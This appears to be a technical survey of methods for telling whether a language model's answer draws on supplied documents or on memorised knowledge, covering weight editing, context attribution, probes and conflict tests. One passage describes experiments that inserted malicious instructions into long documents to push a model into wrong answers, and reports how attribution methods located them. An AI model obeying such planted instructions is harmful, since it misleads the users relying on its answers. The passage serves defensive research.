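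Small changes to a model's weights in certain directions sharply raise its error on a memorised passage. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so the average error over many texts is almost flat along each one. The average stays curved along directions that many texts rely on. Deleting the flat directions should therefore remove memorised text and leave general abilities in place.

For a weight matrix W, the method collects the activations that enter it and the gradients on its output side, which show how changes there would affect the error. It finds the main directions of variation in each: vⱼ for the activations, with strength μⱼ, and uᵢ for the gradients, with strength λᵢ. The matrix then splits into pieces:

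W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The product λᵢμⱼ estimates the curvature of each piece. The researchers kept the most curved pieces until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and then tested what it could still do:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
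| Answering from a supplied text (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The gap between results on open-book and closed-book questions suggests that finding a fact in the context and recalling one from the weights depend on partly different mechanisms. Accuracy fell most on rarer facts. It dropped by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on naming countries' largest cities.

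Arithmetic doesn't fit a division between retrieval and use. In one problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit harmed arithmetic, which is a form of use, more than it harmed factual recall, and it barely affected the model's ability to retrieve an answer from a supplied text. After the same edit, a warranty assistant might still find "two years" on the sheet but get the expiry date wrong. The method seems to separate widely shared mechanisms from narrowly used ones. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorised sums or because exact calculation needs specialised weights.

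The edit also doesn't record what the model retrieves for a particular answer, so it is useful to an overseer mainly as an experiment. The experiment is also limited because the edited model kept most of its closed-book recall, and the researchers warn that memorised text may come back after further training. A later study, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), measures curvature with respect to the input in image generators, so it doesn't show whether the weights of newer language models separate in the same way.

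### What the rest of the model still knows

For the models with a separate memory, researchers can check for leftover knowledge by switching the memory off. Zhao and colleagues, Feldman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues all did this:

| Model | Task | Memory on | Memory off | Ordinary model of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory model, 382 million parameters | Completing factual statements | 58.1% | 38.5% | 52.0% |
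| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | Completing factual statements | 47.4% | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | Questions on rarely viewed subjects | 46.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | Not tested |

The drop in score when the memory is turned off shows how much the model relied on it. Comparing the model without its memory to an ordinary model is a better test of whether training kept facts out of the weights. Without their databases, both limited memory models completed clearly fewer factual statements correctly than ordinary models did, but they still completed more than a quarter. Some of these may have been guessable from the wording. On rarely viewed subjects, the ordinary model scored so low that the small gap between 13.5% and 16.2% is almost no evidence of what training kept out.

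Engram's training doesn't prevent the rest of the network from also learning the facts stored in its memory. When Cheng and colleagues turned off the memory in their own model, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the network had always had the memory during training, so some of the drop may come from other disruption caused by removing it rather than from missing facts.

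Separate storage makes facts easier to change in both designs, but only the database has entries an overseer can read. Even with the database, a model could look up "two years" and still answer "one year" because it learned that term in training. Because the entry is readable, the overseer can test for this as with the warranty sheet, by changing the term and asking again.

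## Measuring which parts of the context an answer depends on

Context attribution scores each part of the context by how much it contributed to an answer the model has already given. With fifty passages in the context, an overseer can use these scores to find the ones that matter, then change them and ask the question again. An overseer who already suspects a particular passage can change it without scoring the context first.

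Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. Split the context into units, such as sentences or passages.
2. Keep the model's original answer fixed.
3. Remove one or more units and measure how likely the model would now be to write that same answer.
4. Turn the changes in likelihood into a score for each unit.

In this test, the model reads the shortened context followed by the old answer and outputs a probability for each token of that answer, without writing a new one. The answer's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is zero for an answer the model was certain to write and more negative for a less likely one. A fall from −0.1 to −4.1 means the probability dropped from about 90% to under 2%. To score one sentence of a longer answer, an overseer adds up the logarithms for that sentence's tokens only.

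*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) points out that attribution can also find a source the model misread. The misread passage can get a high score even though nothing in the context supports the answer, because the answer would have been different without that passage.

### Removing one unit at a time

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the change in log-probability when one unit is missing:

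τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ).

Here R is the answer, Q the question, C the context and sᵢ the unit. A large positive score means the answer became much less likely without the unit. For n units, the model must process the text n + 1 times, once with all the units and once without each unit.

Leave-one-out fails when two passages state the same fact. Suppose the warranty sheet and an order email both give the two-year term, and the answer's log-probability is −0.1 with either passage or both, and −4.1 with neither. Without the sheet, the model still has the email, so the sheet's score is −0.1 − (−0.1) = 0. The email scores 0 for the same reason. Both passages therefore appear irrelevant, although together they make the answer about 55 times more likely.

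Search systems often return such duplicates. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that several retrieved documents may contain the content needed for a correct answer, in the same or different words.

### Averaging over combinations

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with duplicates by testing each unit alongside different combinations of the others. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order. A passage's Shapley value is the average rise in log-probability when it joins:

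φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with sᵢ) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of the other units.

The function v(S) is the log-probability of the answer when the context contains only the units in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly those in S come before sᵢ.

The sheet and the email can be added in two orders. In either order, the first passage raises the log-probability from −4.1 to −0.1, a gain of 4.0, and the second adds nothing. Each passage therefore has a Shapley value of (4.0 + 0) / 2 = 2.0, and the two values add up to the full effect.

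Facts can also matter only in combination, like the purchase date on the receipt and the term on the warranty sheet. The table compares the two situations, with the same illustrative numbers:

| | Both passages state the same fact | The answer needs a fact from each passage |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with neither | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Log-probability with only one | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Log-probability with both | −0.1 | −0.1 |
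| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 4.0 |
| Gain from each passage alone | 4.0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Shapley values avoid the misleading zeros, but they are the same in both columns, so they don't distinguish passages that repeat the same information from facts that the model needs together. This distinction matters when correcting an error. Correcting one of two passages that give the same wrong term may not change the answer, but correcting either of two facts that the model needs together probably will. An overseer can tell these cases apart by testing each passage alone as well as removing it.

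Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations and fifty have more than a quadrillion, so researchers usually average over a random sample of passage orders. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates exact values, which is feasible only when there are few documents.

Other methods make exact values practical to compute by changing the quantity they measure. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of its best rating for each key point. Sources with the same information share the credit, but the ratings measure support, so a source can score well even if the model never used it to write the answer.

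*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens in the context, so readers can trace a particular number or name. The method stores each context token with a vector representing the text before it. For a token in the answer, it finds the stored entries with the most similar preceding text and takes a vote among them to predict the token. It then calculates exact Shapley values for this vote, which it uses as a proxy for the language model. A context token can get a positive score only if it matches the answer token. The method therefore suits copied facts, but it can't trace the "2026" in a calculated expiry date back to the words "two years".

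### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite removes many units at once. It represents each test as a list v of ones and zeros, with 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for one that goes, and measures f(v), the probability of the original answer with that context. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a straight line, so the method converts them to g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. It then fits a linear model, called a surrogate, by choosing a constant b and a weight wᵢ for each unit to minimise

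Σⱼ [g(vⱼ) − b − Σᵢ wᵢvⱼᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The first part is the prediction error over all the tests. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that pushes the weights of unimportant units to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

Because of the penalty, the method needs few tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In theory, if k of the d units matter, the number of tests needs to grow only in proportion to k log d. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 tests with random removals were enough to fit a context of 98 sentences. On questions and news summaries, 32 tests were enough for the method to match or beat every simpler one they tried, including leave-one-out. Adding up attention weights did almost as well with Llama-3-8B but badly with Phi-3-mini.

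Duplicates cause a different problem here. When we fit the surrogate without the penalty to all four combinations of the sheet and the email, it gives each passage a weight of about 3.2, so neither looks irrelevant. But it also predicts that removing just one would lower g by about 3.2, when the true change is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on a few removals not used to fit it.

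### Making attribution cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out with four techniques:

- **Caching.** Removing a late sentence doesn't affect how the model processes the sentences before it, so the program reuses those calculations. This halves the work in theory and gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice.
- **Working from large units to small ones.** The program scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest, and scores sentences only within those. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
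- **Using a smaller model.** Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a related model with 70 billion. With 1 billion parameters the correlation was 0.88.
- **Pruning.** The smaller model discards unimportant units and the large model scores the rest.

Combinations of these techniques ran over 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, which made attribution about 30 times faster than generating the answer. However, they still approximate the leave-one-out score, so even a perfect approximation would give the duplicated warranty term a score of 0. Scoring paragraphs first helps if both copies are in the same paragraph, because removing it removes both, but the sentences containing the copies will still each score 0.

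*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the K most important units of the context. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one unit. With 200 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25. For n passages and e random orders, the number of model calls is proportional to K·e·log n for this search, compared with e·n for estimating every passage's Shapley value by sampling.

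The program also averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. "Bob is taller than Charlie" helps to show that Alice is taller than Charlie only if "Alice is taller than Bob" is already in the context, so including the orders where it is missing lowers the score.

They tested the methods on long documents by inserting the same malicious instruction in five random places, which made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer. The table gives the range over three sets of documents:

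| Method | Flagged passages that contained the instruction | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 |
| Shapley, five random orders | 68–79% | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 72–90% | 362–648 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in the context. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, but the experiment favored this method because a single copy was enough to produce the wrong answer. The method would miss the receipt and the warranty sheet, which have to be read together.

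*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose each new test, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The program keeps an estimate of each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights, builds a context from the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, measures the answer's average log-probability per token given that context, and updates its estimates.

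This method reached the same quality as others with up to 30% fewer model calls. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, its top sentence matched evidence marked by human annotators 78% of the time with 40 calls per question, compared with 68% for a Shapley-based method. On news summaries the two performed almost equally. Pan and colleagues warn that the search can settle too early on a poor set of sentences. With duplicates, for example, it might keep selecting one copy without showing that the other would have worked as well.

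The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict how removing parts of the context would change the answer. Its scores were about as good as those of methods that need far more computation.

**Sketching.** None of these shortcuts has a guarantee on its error for a real model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives one for leave-one-out, under an assumption about the model. Each unit gets a weight wᵢ that gradually fades it out, from 0 when it is fully present to 1 when the model can no longer attend to it. Let φ(w) be the answer's log-probability at those weights. The task is to estimate φ(eᵢ), where eᵢ hides unit i and leaves everything else visible.

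1. One pass forwards and backwards through the network gives φ with the full context, and its slope with respect to every weight.
2. The slopes alone would be accurate only if φ changed in a straight line, so the program picks random directions and calculates how the slopes bend along each one. One such calculation, a sketch, carries information about every unit at once.
3. For each unit, the program averages the estimates from several sketches after discarding the extremes, and adds the result to the straight-line estimate.
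4. It hides the units with the least certain estimates one by one and measures those effects exactly.

With probability 0.99, every estimate has an error of at most a constant times ε, using a number of calls proportional to

min{ n, √log(1/ε) / ε }.

For long contexts, the number of calls to the model depends on the accuracy required, not on the context's length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer calls by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass through the model because it calculates first derivatives and several orders of higher derivatives.

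The guarantee requires the model to be stable. If T⁽ʳ⁾ collects the order-r coefficients in the Taylor expansion of φ, their overall size must satisfy ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ for every B > 0, where the bound α(B) doesn't grow with the context. Roughly, the coefficients must quickly become negligible as the order rises. Liaw and colleagues checked this on one prompt of 12 passages with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the coefficients shrank over the first four orders. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that testing all 12 passages directly might have been faster. It is still unknown whether large models are stable on long, messy contexts. Even exact leave-one-out values would be zero for duplicate passages, because removing one copy leaves the other in the context.

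The methods differ widely in how many times they run the model on a context of n units:

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 |
| AttriBoT | Up to about n, mostly shorter or on a smaller model |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ |
| Sampled Shapley values | Proportional to e·n |
| TracLLM with Shapley values | Proportional to K·e·log n |
| ContextCite | 32 in the smallest tests |
| Bandit search | A fixed budget, such as 20, 40 or 60 |
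| Sketching | Proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, at a higher cost per call |

### Testing the scores

Researchers rarely know which sentences a model really used, so they usually test attribution scores by removing more text. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring units together:

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k units).

A larger drop means that the method found more important units. The linear datamodelling score instead checks predictions about random removals. For each one, the researcher adds up the scores of the units that remain, then measures how well these totals rank the removals by the actual probability of the answer:

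LDS = ρ( {f(vⱼ)}, {Σᵢ τᵢvⱼᵢ} ).

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly.

Each measure favours methods that work the way it does. With k = 1, the top-k drop is the leave-one-out score of the chosen unit, so no method can beat exact leave-one-out. ContextCite fits its weights to the effects of random removals, and the linear datamodelling score tests how well a method predicts those effects. A measure can also miss the same dependencies that a method misses. In the example with the duplicated term, a method that correctly picks out the warranty sheet gets a top-1 drop of zero. Its top-2 drop would be 4.0 if it ranked both copies highest.

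Trinh and colleagues therefore measured how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only the top k passages, and how much is lost when those passages are removed. On cybersecurity questions that each came with six passages, Qwen3-32B kept the entire gain when it saw only the three passages TracLLM ranked highest. Removing those three reduced the gain by only 44%, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information.

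This kind of test can change which method looks best. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, ContextCite had a linear datamodelling score of 0.87 and TokenShapley only 0.12. On the cybersecurity questions, TokenShapley scored slightly higher on a combined measure of the two accuracy tests, 0.53 to 0.49. A high score on removal tests is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the passages a model needs to answer correctly. These results don't establish that TokenShapley is better, because the questions also differed and ContextCite scored clearly higher on both measures with Llama-3-8B.

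### Choosing units and reading the results

Most of these studies use sentences or short passages as units. Scoring whole documents takes little compute but doesn't show the overseer which line mattered. Single words give more detail but depend heavily on one another, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their linear model predicted the effects of removing words less accurately than the effects of removing sentences.

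Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Suppose a sheet reads "The X1 has a one-year warranty. The X2 has a two-year warranty. It starts on the day of delivery." Without the second sentence, "it" refers to the X1's warranty. The change in log-probability then reflects both the loss of the two-year term and the changed meaning of the third sentence. Removing whole paragraphs instead reduces this problem but makes the scores less precise. The sentence could also be replaced with a placeholder, though the placeholder may itself affect the model's output.

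Attribution can also miss the sources of an answer with several steps. If the model writes "Cover ended on 3 March 2026. The device is therefore not covered," the second sentence may get no attribution to either document, because the model can read the date in its own first sentence. An overseer has to trace the first sentence too and treat it as a source for the second.

ContextCite with 32 removals takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, but the calls can run in parallel, and the same calls can be used for every sentence of the answer. Total compute depends on how often someone needs the scores, so a company could limit it by running ContextCite only on answers that a customer disputes.

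Most methods also need the model's log-probabilities, which some commercial providers don't reveal. Wang and colleagues instead have the model answer again from the shortened context and measure how much the wording overlaps with the original answer. This could miss an important change, since "the device is covered" and "the device is not covered" differ by one word. Log-probabilities can falsely suggest a change, because they fall when the model would reach the same conclusion in different words. For a yes-or-no question like the warranty one, it also helps to compare the new yes or no with the old one.

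A relevant passage can score near zero if the context contains a duplicate or if the model learned the fact during training. Trinh and colleagues consider the second case especially risky when developers use the scores as a training reward for citations.

A high score shows that the answer depended on a passage, but the model may still have reasoned badly from it. If the model takes "two years" from the warranty sheet and then adds the years incorrectly, the sheet can score just as high as it would for a correct answer. Bad sources can also score high. Wang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce after reading a joke on Reddit. A good attribution method should rank that joke first. ContextCite ranked planted instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which helps an overseer find attacks that the model wrongly followed.

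The scores can still make it easier to check whether an answer is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for each of its own answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones better this way than when it had the entire context.

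## Telling whether an answer came from the context or from memory

In the example with the duplicated warranty term, the model couldn't have answered without the warranty sheet or the order email. Suppose it had also learned the two-year term in training. The answer's log-probability with neither passage is now −0.3 instead of −4.1:

| | Model doesn't know the term | Model knows the term |
|---|---|---|
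| Neither passage | −4.1 | −0.3 |
| One passage or both | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For the model that knows the term, the first passage added to the context contributes 0.2 and the second contributes nothing. Each passage's Shapley value therefore falls from 2.0 to (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1, although both passages still state the term and support the answer. An overseer who sees a score of 0.1 can't tell whether the passage is irrelevant or the model already knew the fact.

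A score of 0.1 is about right as a measure of dependence, because the model would probably have given the same answer without either passage. But someone could misread the score as meaning that the passage doesn't support the answer. Trinh and colleagues therefore separate the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge in it.

### Controlling what the model knows

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers can't look up which facts a model has seen. Trinh and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning models, which means training finished models further, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On multiple-choice questions without any context, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

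They then built WMDP-Cyber++, a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from a collection the model never saw during fine-tuning. For each question, a search found ten candidates in each collection, and GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the three highest-rated from each collection, shuffled them, and had GPT-4o add linking phrases so that the six would read as one document.

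They scored attribution methods on four metrics:

- **Base-model context attribution score (BCS)** measures how well a method picks out the passages that the model needs before fine-tuning. It combines the two accuracy tests from the previous section: U, the share of the accuracy gain that remains with only the top k passages, and R, the share lost without them. BCS = √(U × R).
- **Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC)** compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It equals 1 when the rankings match, and half of its weight depends on whether the top passage is the same.
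- **Attribution preservation score (APS)** is the harmonic mean of those two scores, 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC), so it is high only when both are high.
- **Source separation precision (SSP)** is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as "in the weights" or "only in the context". Guessing gives 0.5.

The rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed poorly, with CAC between 0.34 and 0.56 across four methods and three models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the worst results were barely better than chance. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine comparisons but some of the least consistent rankings. After fine-tuning, the scores fell for the three methods that use log-probabilities. TokenShapley compares internal vectors instead, and its scores barely changed, but its CAC was still only 0.42 to 0.46.

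Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage that contributed to the answer before fine-tuning should still count afterwards. That is reasonable if the score is meant to find supporting evidence, but a score meant to measure dependence should change once the model can answer without the passage.

The methods did even worse at labelling the source. To turn AttriBoT and TokenShapley scores into labels, the researchers labelled a passage "context" if it received at least an equal share of the total score, which is one sixth here. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also took into account how well the model could answer with no context. The best SSP of any method was 0.52.

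The labels may account for some of this. They record where a passage came from, and the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly without context. A passage labeled "context" may therefore have contributed nothing to the answer. The model may also have learned the passage's contents in its original training. Even a perfect detector of what the model used would fail to match some of these labels.

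Trinh and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning is a stand-in for ordinary training. A model trained on three passes through a small collection may store the collection's facts differently from one that learned them from scattered texts over a much longer training run.

### Reading the source from activations

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked inside the network instead, with a probe that classifies an answer as coming from context or memory. To train it, they needed examples whose source they already knew, so they arranged for the model to have only one source at a time:

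1. They took passages from Wikipedia and selected up to three names in each.
2. They tested whether the model could produce each name without the passage, using three kinds of prompt. One success was enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knew the name, GPT-4o mini deleted every mention of it from the passage. The model then had to recall it, which gave a "memory" example.
4. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in the passage and deleted a different one, so that the deletion wouldn't give away the label. This gave a "context" example.
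5. They ended each passage with a cue such as "The [description] is called" and recorded the model's activations as it supplied the name.

The resulting dataset, AttriWiki, has between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main probe blends the activations from all the layers and converts the blend into a probability that the name came from memory:

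p = σ(w · Σ αₗhₗ + b).

Here hₗ is the activation vector at layer l, αₗ is that layer's share of the blend, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training determines w, b and each αₗ.

On articles held out from its training, the probe had an F1 score of about 0.92 at the first token of the answer and up to 0.96 at the last token of the name. F1 is 1 when every label is correct. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone predicts some of the labels. For instance, memory examples use more general vocabulary about countries and nationalities.

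Brink and colleagues then tested whether the probe had learned a shortcut:

| Question and passage | Where the answer should come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's exact words appear in an unrelated passage | Memory | 72.4% of labels correct |
| Known fact, irrelevant passage | Memory | 92% labelled memory |
| Known fact, passage that states it | Either | 87.1% labelled context |

The 92% shows that the probe doesn't simply answer "context" whenever there is a passage. The decoy test in the top row was harder. A more complex probe with slightly better main scores got only 54.1% of the decoys right, so high accuracy on AttriWiki doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned to detect the source. Some of the errors may be due to flaws in the test, because nobody verified that the decoy passages were unrelated.

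Brink and colleagues conclude from the 87.1% that models mostly use the context when either source could supply the answer. The figure does rule out the possibility that the probe only detects whether the fact is in the weights. But the labels here can't be checked independently, and the probe was never trained on examples with both sources available. The decoys suggest that the probe is more likely to output "context" when the answer's words appear there. Some of the 87.1% may therefore be answers that the model recalled from memory while the same words were in the context.

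For the warranty question, the probe has two further limits. Its training set of names excluded quantities and specific dates, such as "two years" or "3 March 2024". It also gives each answer a single label, but the model might work out an expiry date by combining a purchase date from the receipt with a warranty term from memory. Each new model needs its own probe, which takes a few dollars in API calls and about ten hours on one GPU to build. Running the probe after that takes almost no compute.

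### Contradicting what the model knows

An overseer without access to the activations can run a simpler test by asking the question without a document, then asking it again with one that contradicts the model's answer. For example, if the model first answers that a term is one year and the document gives two, the second answer shows whether the model followed the document or its memory.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tried this on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The document was a single sentence with a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed it:

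| Model | Document alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

For the last column, which comes from 100 of the questions, the prompt told the models to use only the document, and all five did so essentially every time. This instruction made the biggest difference for the three commercial models.

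Without a document, the models knew only 40% to 62% of the answers, so not all of these were real conflicts. In a version of the test that quoted the model's earlier answer back to it, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. GPT-5.5 followed the document about 98% of the time in both groups, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it did so.

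Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, screened questions more strictly, keeping one only if the model gave the same answer under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. When they told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its answer, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one, so the instruction didn't stop the model from using the passage. GPT-5.5 was far less swayed by contradictions in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, and the contradiction was one sentence instead of a passage.

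The opposite instruction, to answer from the passage alone, didn't fully work either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the passage matched it.

A model acting as a judge can have the same trouble. Sun and colleagues describe a question that asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, paired with a passage that recommended motor oil. The tested model agreed with the reference answer, which was yes, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous.

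Other studies found very different rates. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, the context was a set of facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and wrong context misled an ordinary model on only 20% of the questions it could answer correctly alone. AdaCAD, a decoding method that pushes the model towards the context when the two sources disagree, raised that figure to 70%. AdaCAD measures how much the sources disagree but does not identify which one is wrong.

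Small changes to a prompt can also reverse the result for a single model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rewording the question changed the share of answers that came from memory by up to 95 percentage points. They also inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in one model, and lowered it by up to 39 points in another model family.

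Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model has no stable preference between context and memory. A company that wants to know whether its warranty assistant follows the warranty sheet would have to test the assistant with the company's own prompts and documents.

### When the document and memory agree

Even a well-designed conflict test may not show what happens when there is no conflict. One model might always copy the warranty length from the sheet, while another recalls it, checks the sheet and changes its answer only if the two differ. Both would follow the sheet in every conflict test. When the sheet agrees with what they learned, both would answer "two years", but only the first would have taken it from the sheet. Brink and colleagues make a related objection, that conflict tests conflate the source of a fact with how the model settles a disagreement.

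In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found signs that memory helps in ways that can't be seen from wrong answers. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and numbers. The structure and the required reasoning stayed the same, but a model could not know the invented facts from training.

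Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the true documents and 92.30% with the invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, all nine models in the study scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the invented documents. When a model got one of these questions wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so an overseer who checked only for real-world answers would have concluded that memory had little effect.

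The drop may have occurred simply because invented names are harder to work with, so it doesn't prove that the models had been recalling facts from the true documents. Tighidet and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. The low rate of copying is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a document full of invented names contains few cues to the real answer. In the models they tested with partly altered documents, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered when they replaced every detail. Mixing real and false details seems to cause its own difficulties, which is another reason not to assume that a model handles agreement and conflict in the same way.

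### When either source would be enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard philosophical example of this problem to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If the rocks hit together, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and pre-empts Billy's. In either case, the bottle still breaks if one rock is removed, so a removal test can't distinguish the two. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermining causes in the usual way, as causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

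A model might copy "two years" from the sheet while its memory of the term stays inactive as a backup, in which case the answer came from the sheet alone. The answer might also come from both sources, because attention and the multilayer perceptrons add their output to the same running total, so the sheet and the memory can make "two years" more likely at the same time.

Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found backup components in large language models but hadn't yet shown full overdetermination. Causes in a network more often add up, so each has some measurable effect.

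If the effects add up, an overseer can ask how much each source contributed. In the opening table's example, we can treat the passages together as one participant and the model's memory as another. The passages add 4.0 when the model doesn't know the term and 0.2 when it does, so their Shapley value is the average, 2.1. Memory adds 3.8 without the passages and nothing with them, so its value is 1.9. Counting memory as a participant raises the passages' credit from 0.2 to 2.1, which restores half of the 3.8 they lost.

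This calculation requires a copy of the model that doesn't know the fact, such as the one Trinh and colleagues had before fine-tuning. It also gives the same two values whether both sources were active or one was an unused backup. Mueller recommends adding a cause where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. For the warranty, this could show that the sheet and the memory could each produce the answer alone, but an overseer would still have to trace the computation to learn which produced a particular answer.

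Partial information decomposition offers a less forced way to describe the sources than a choice between two labels. As *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) explains, it splits the information that two sources X and Y carry about a target A into four parts:

I(A; X, Y) = Unique(X) + Unique(Y) + Redundant + Synergistic.

The purchase date is unique to the documents, because the model can't have learned it in training. The two-year term is redundant if the documents and the model's memory both contain it. If only the memory contains the term, the expiry date is synergistic, because calculating it requires the purchase date from the documents and the term from memory. Unique, redundant and synergistic information are averages over many cases, so they describe how a system tends to work and can't show where a particular answer came from.

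*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) applies the same idea to causal effects, using a small model that rates how positive a sentence is. In "horribly bad", the two words have largely redundant negative effects. In "not bad", the positive effect appears only when both words are present. Separating the effects of documents and memory in this way would again require a way to switch the memory off.

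## Locating retrieval and use inside the network

An overseer could find out where an answer came from much more easily if they could switch off the model's memory or its access to the documents. Researchers can partly do this by disabling individual attention heads, but they first have to identify the heads involved.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out what an attention head does by studying very small models, with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons. A head has two parts with separate weights. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value circuit determines what it writes after reading them.

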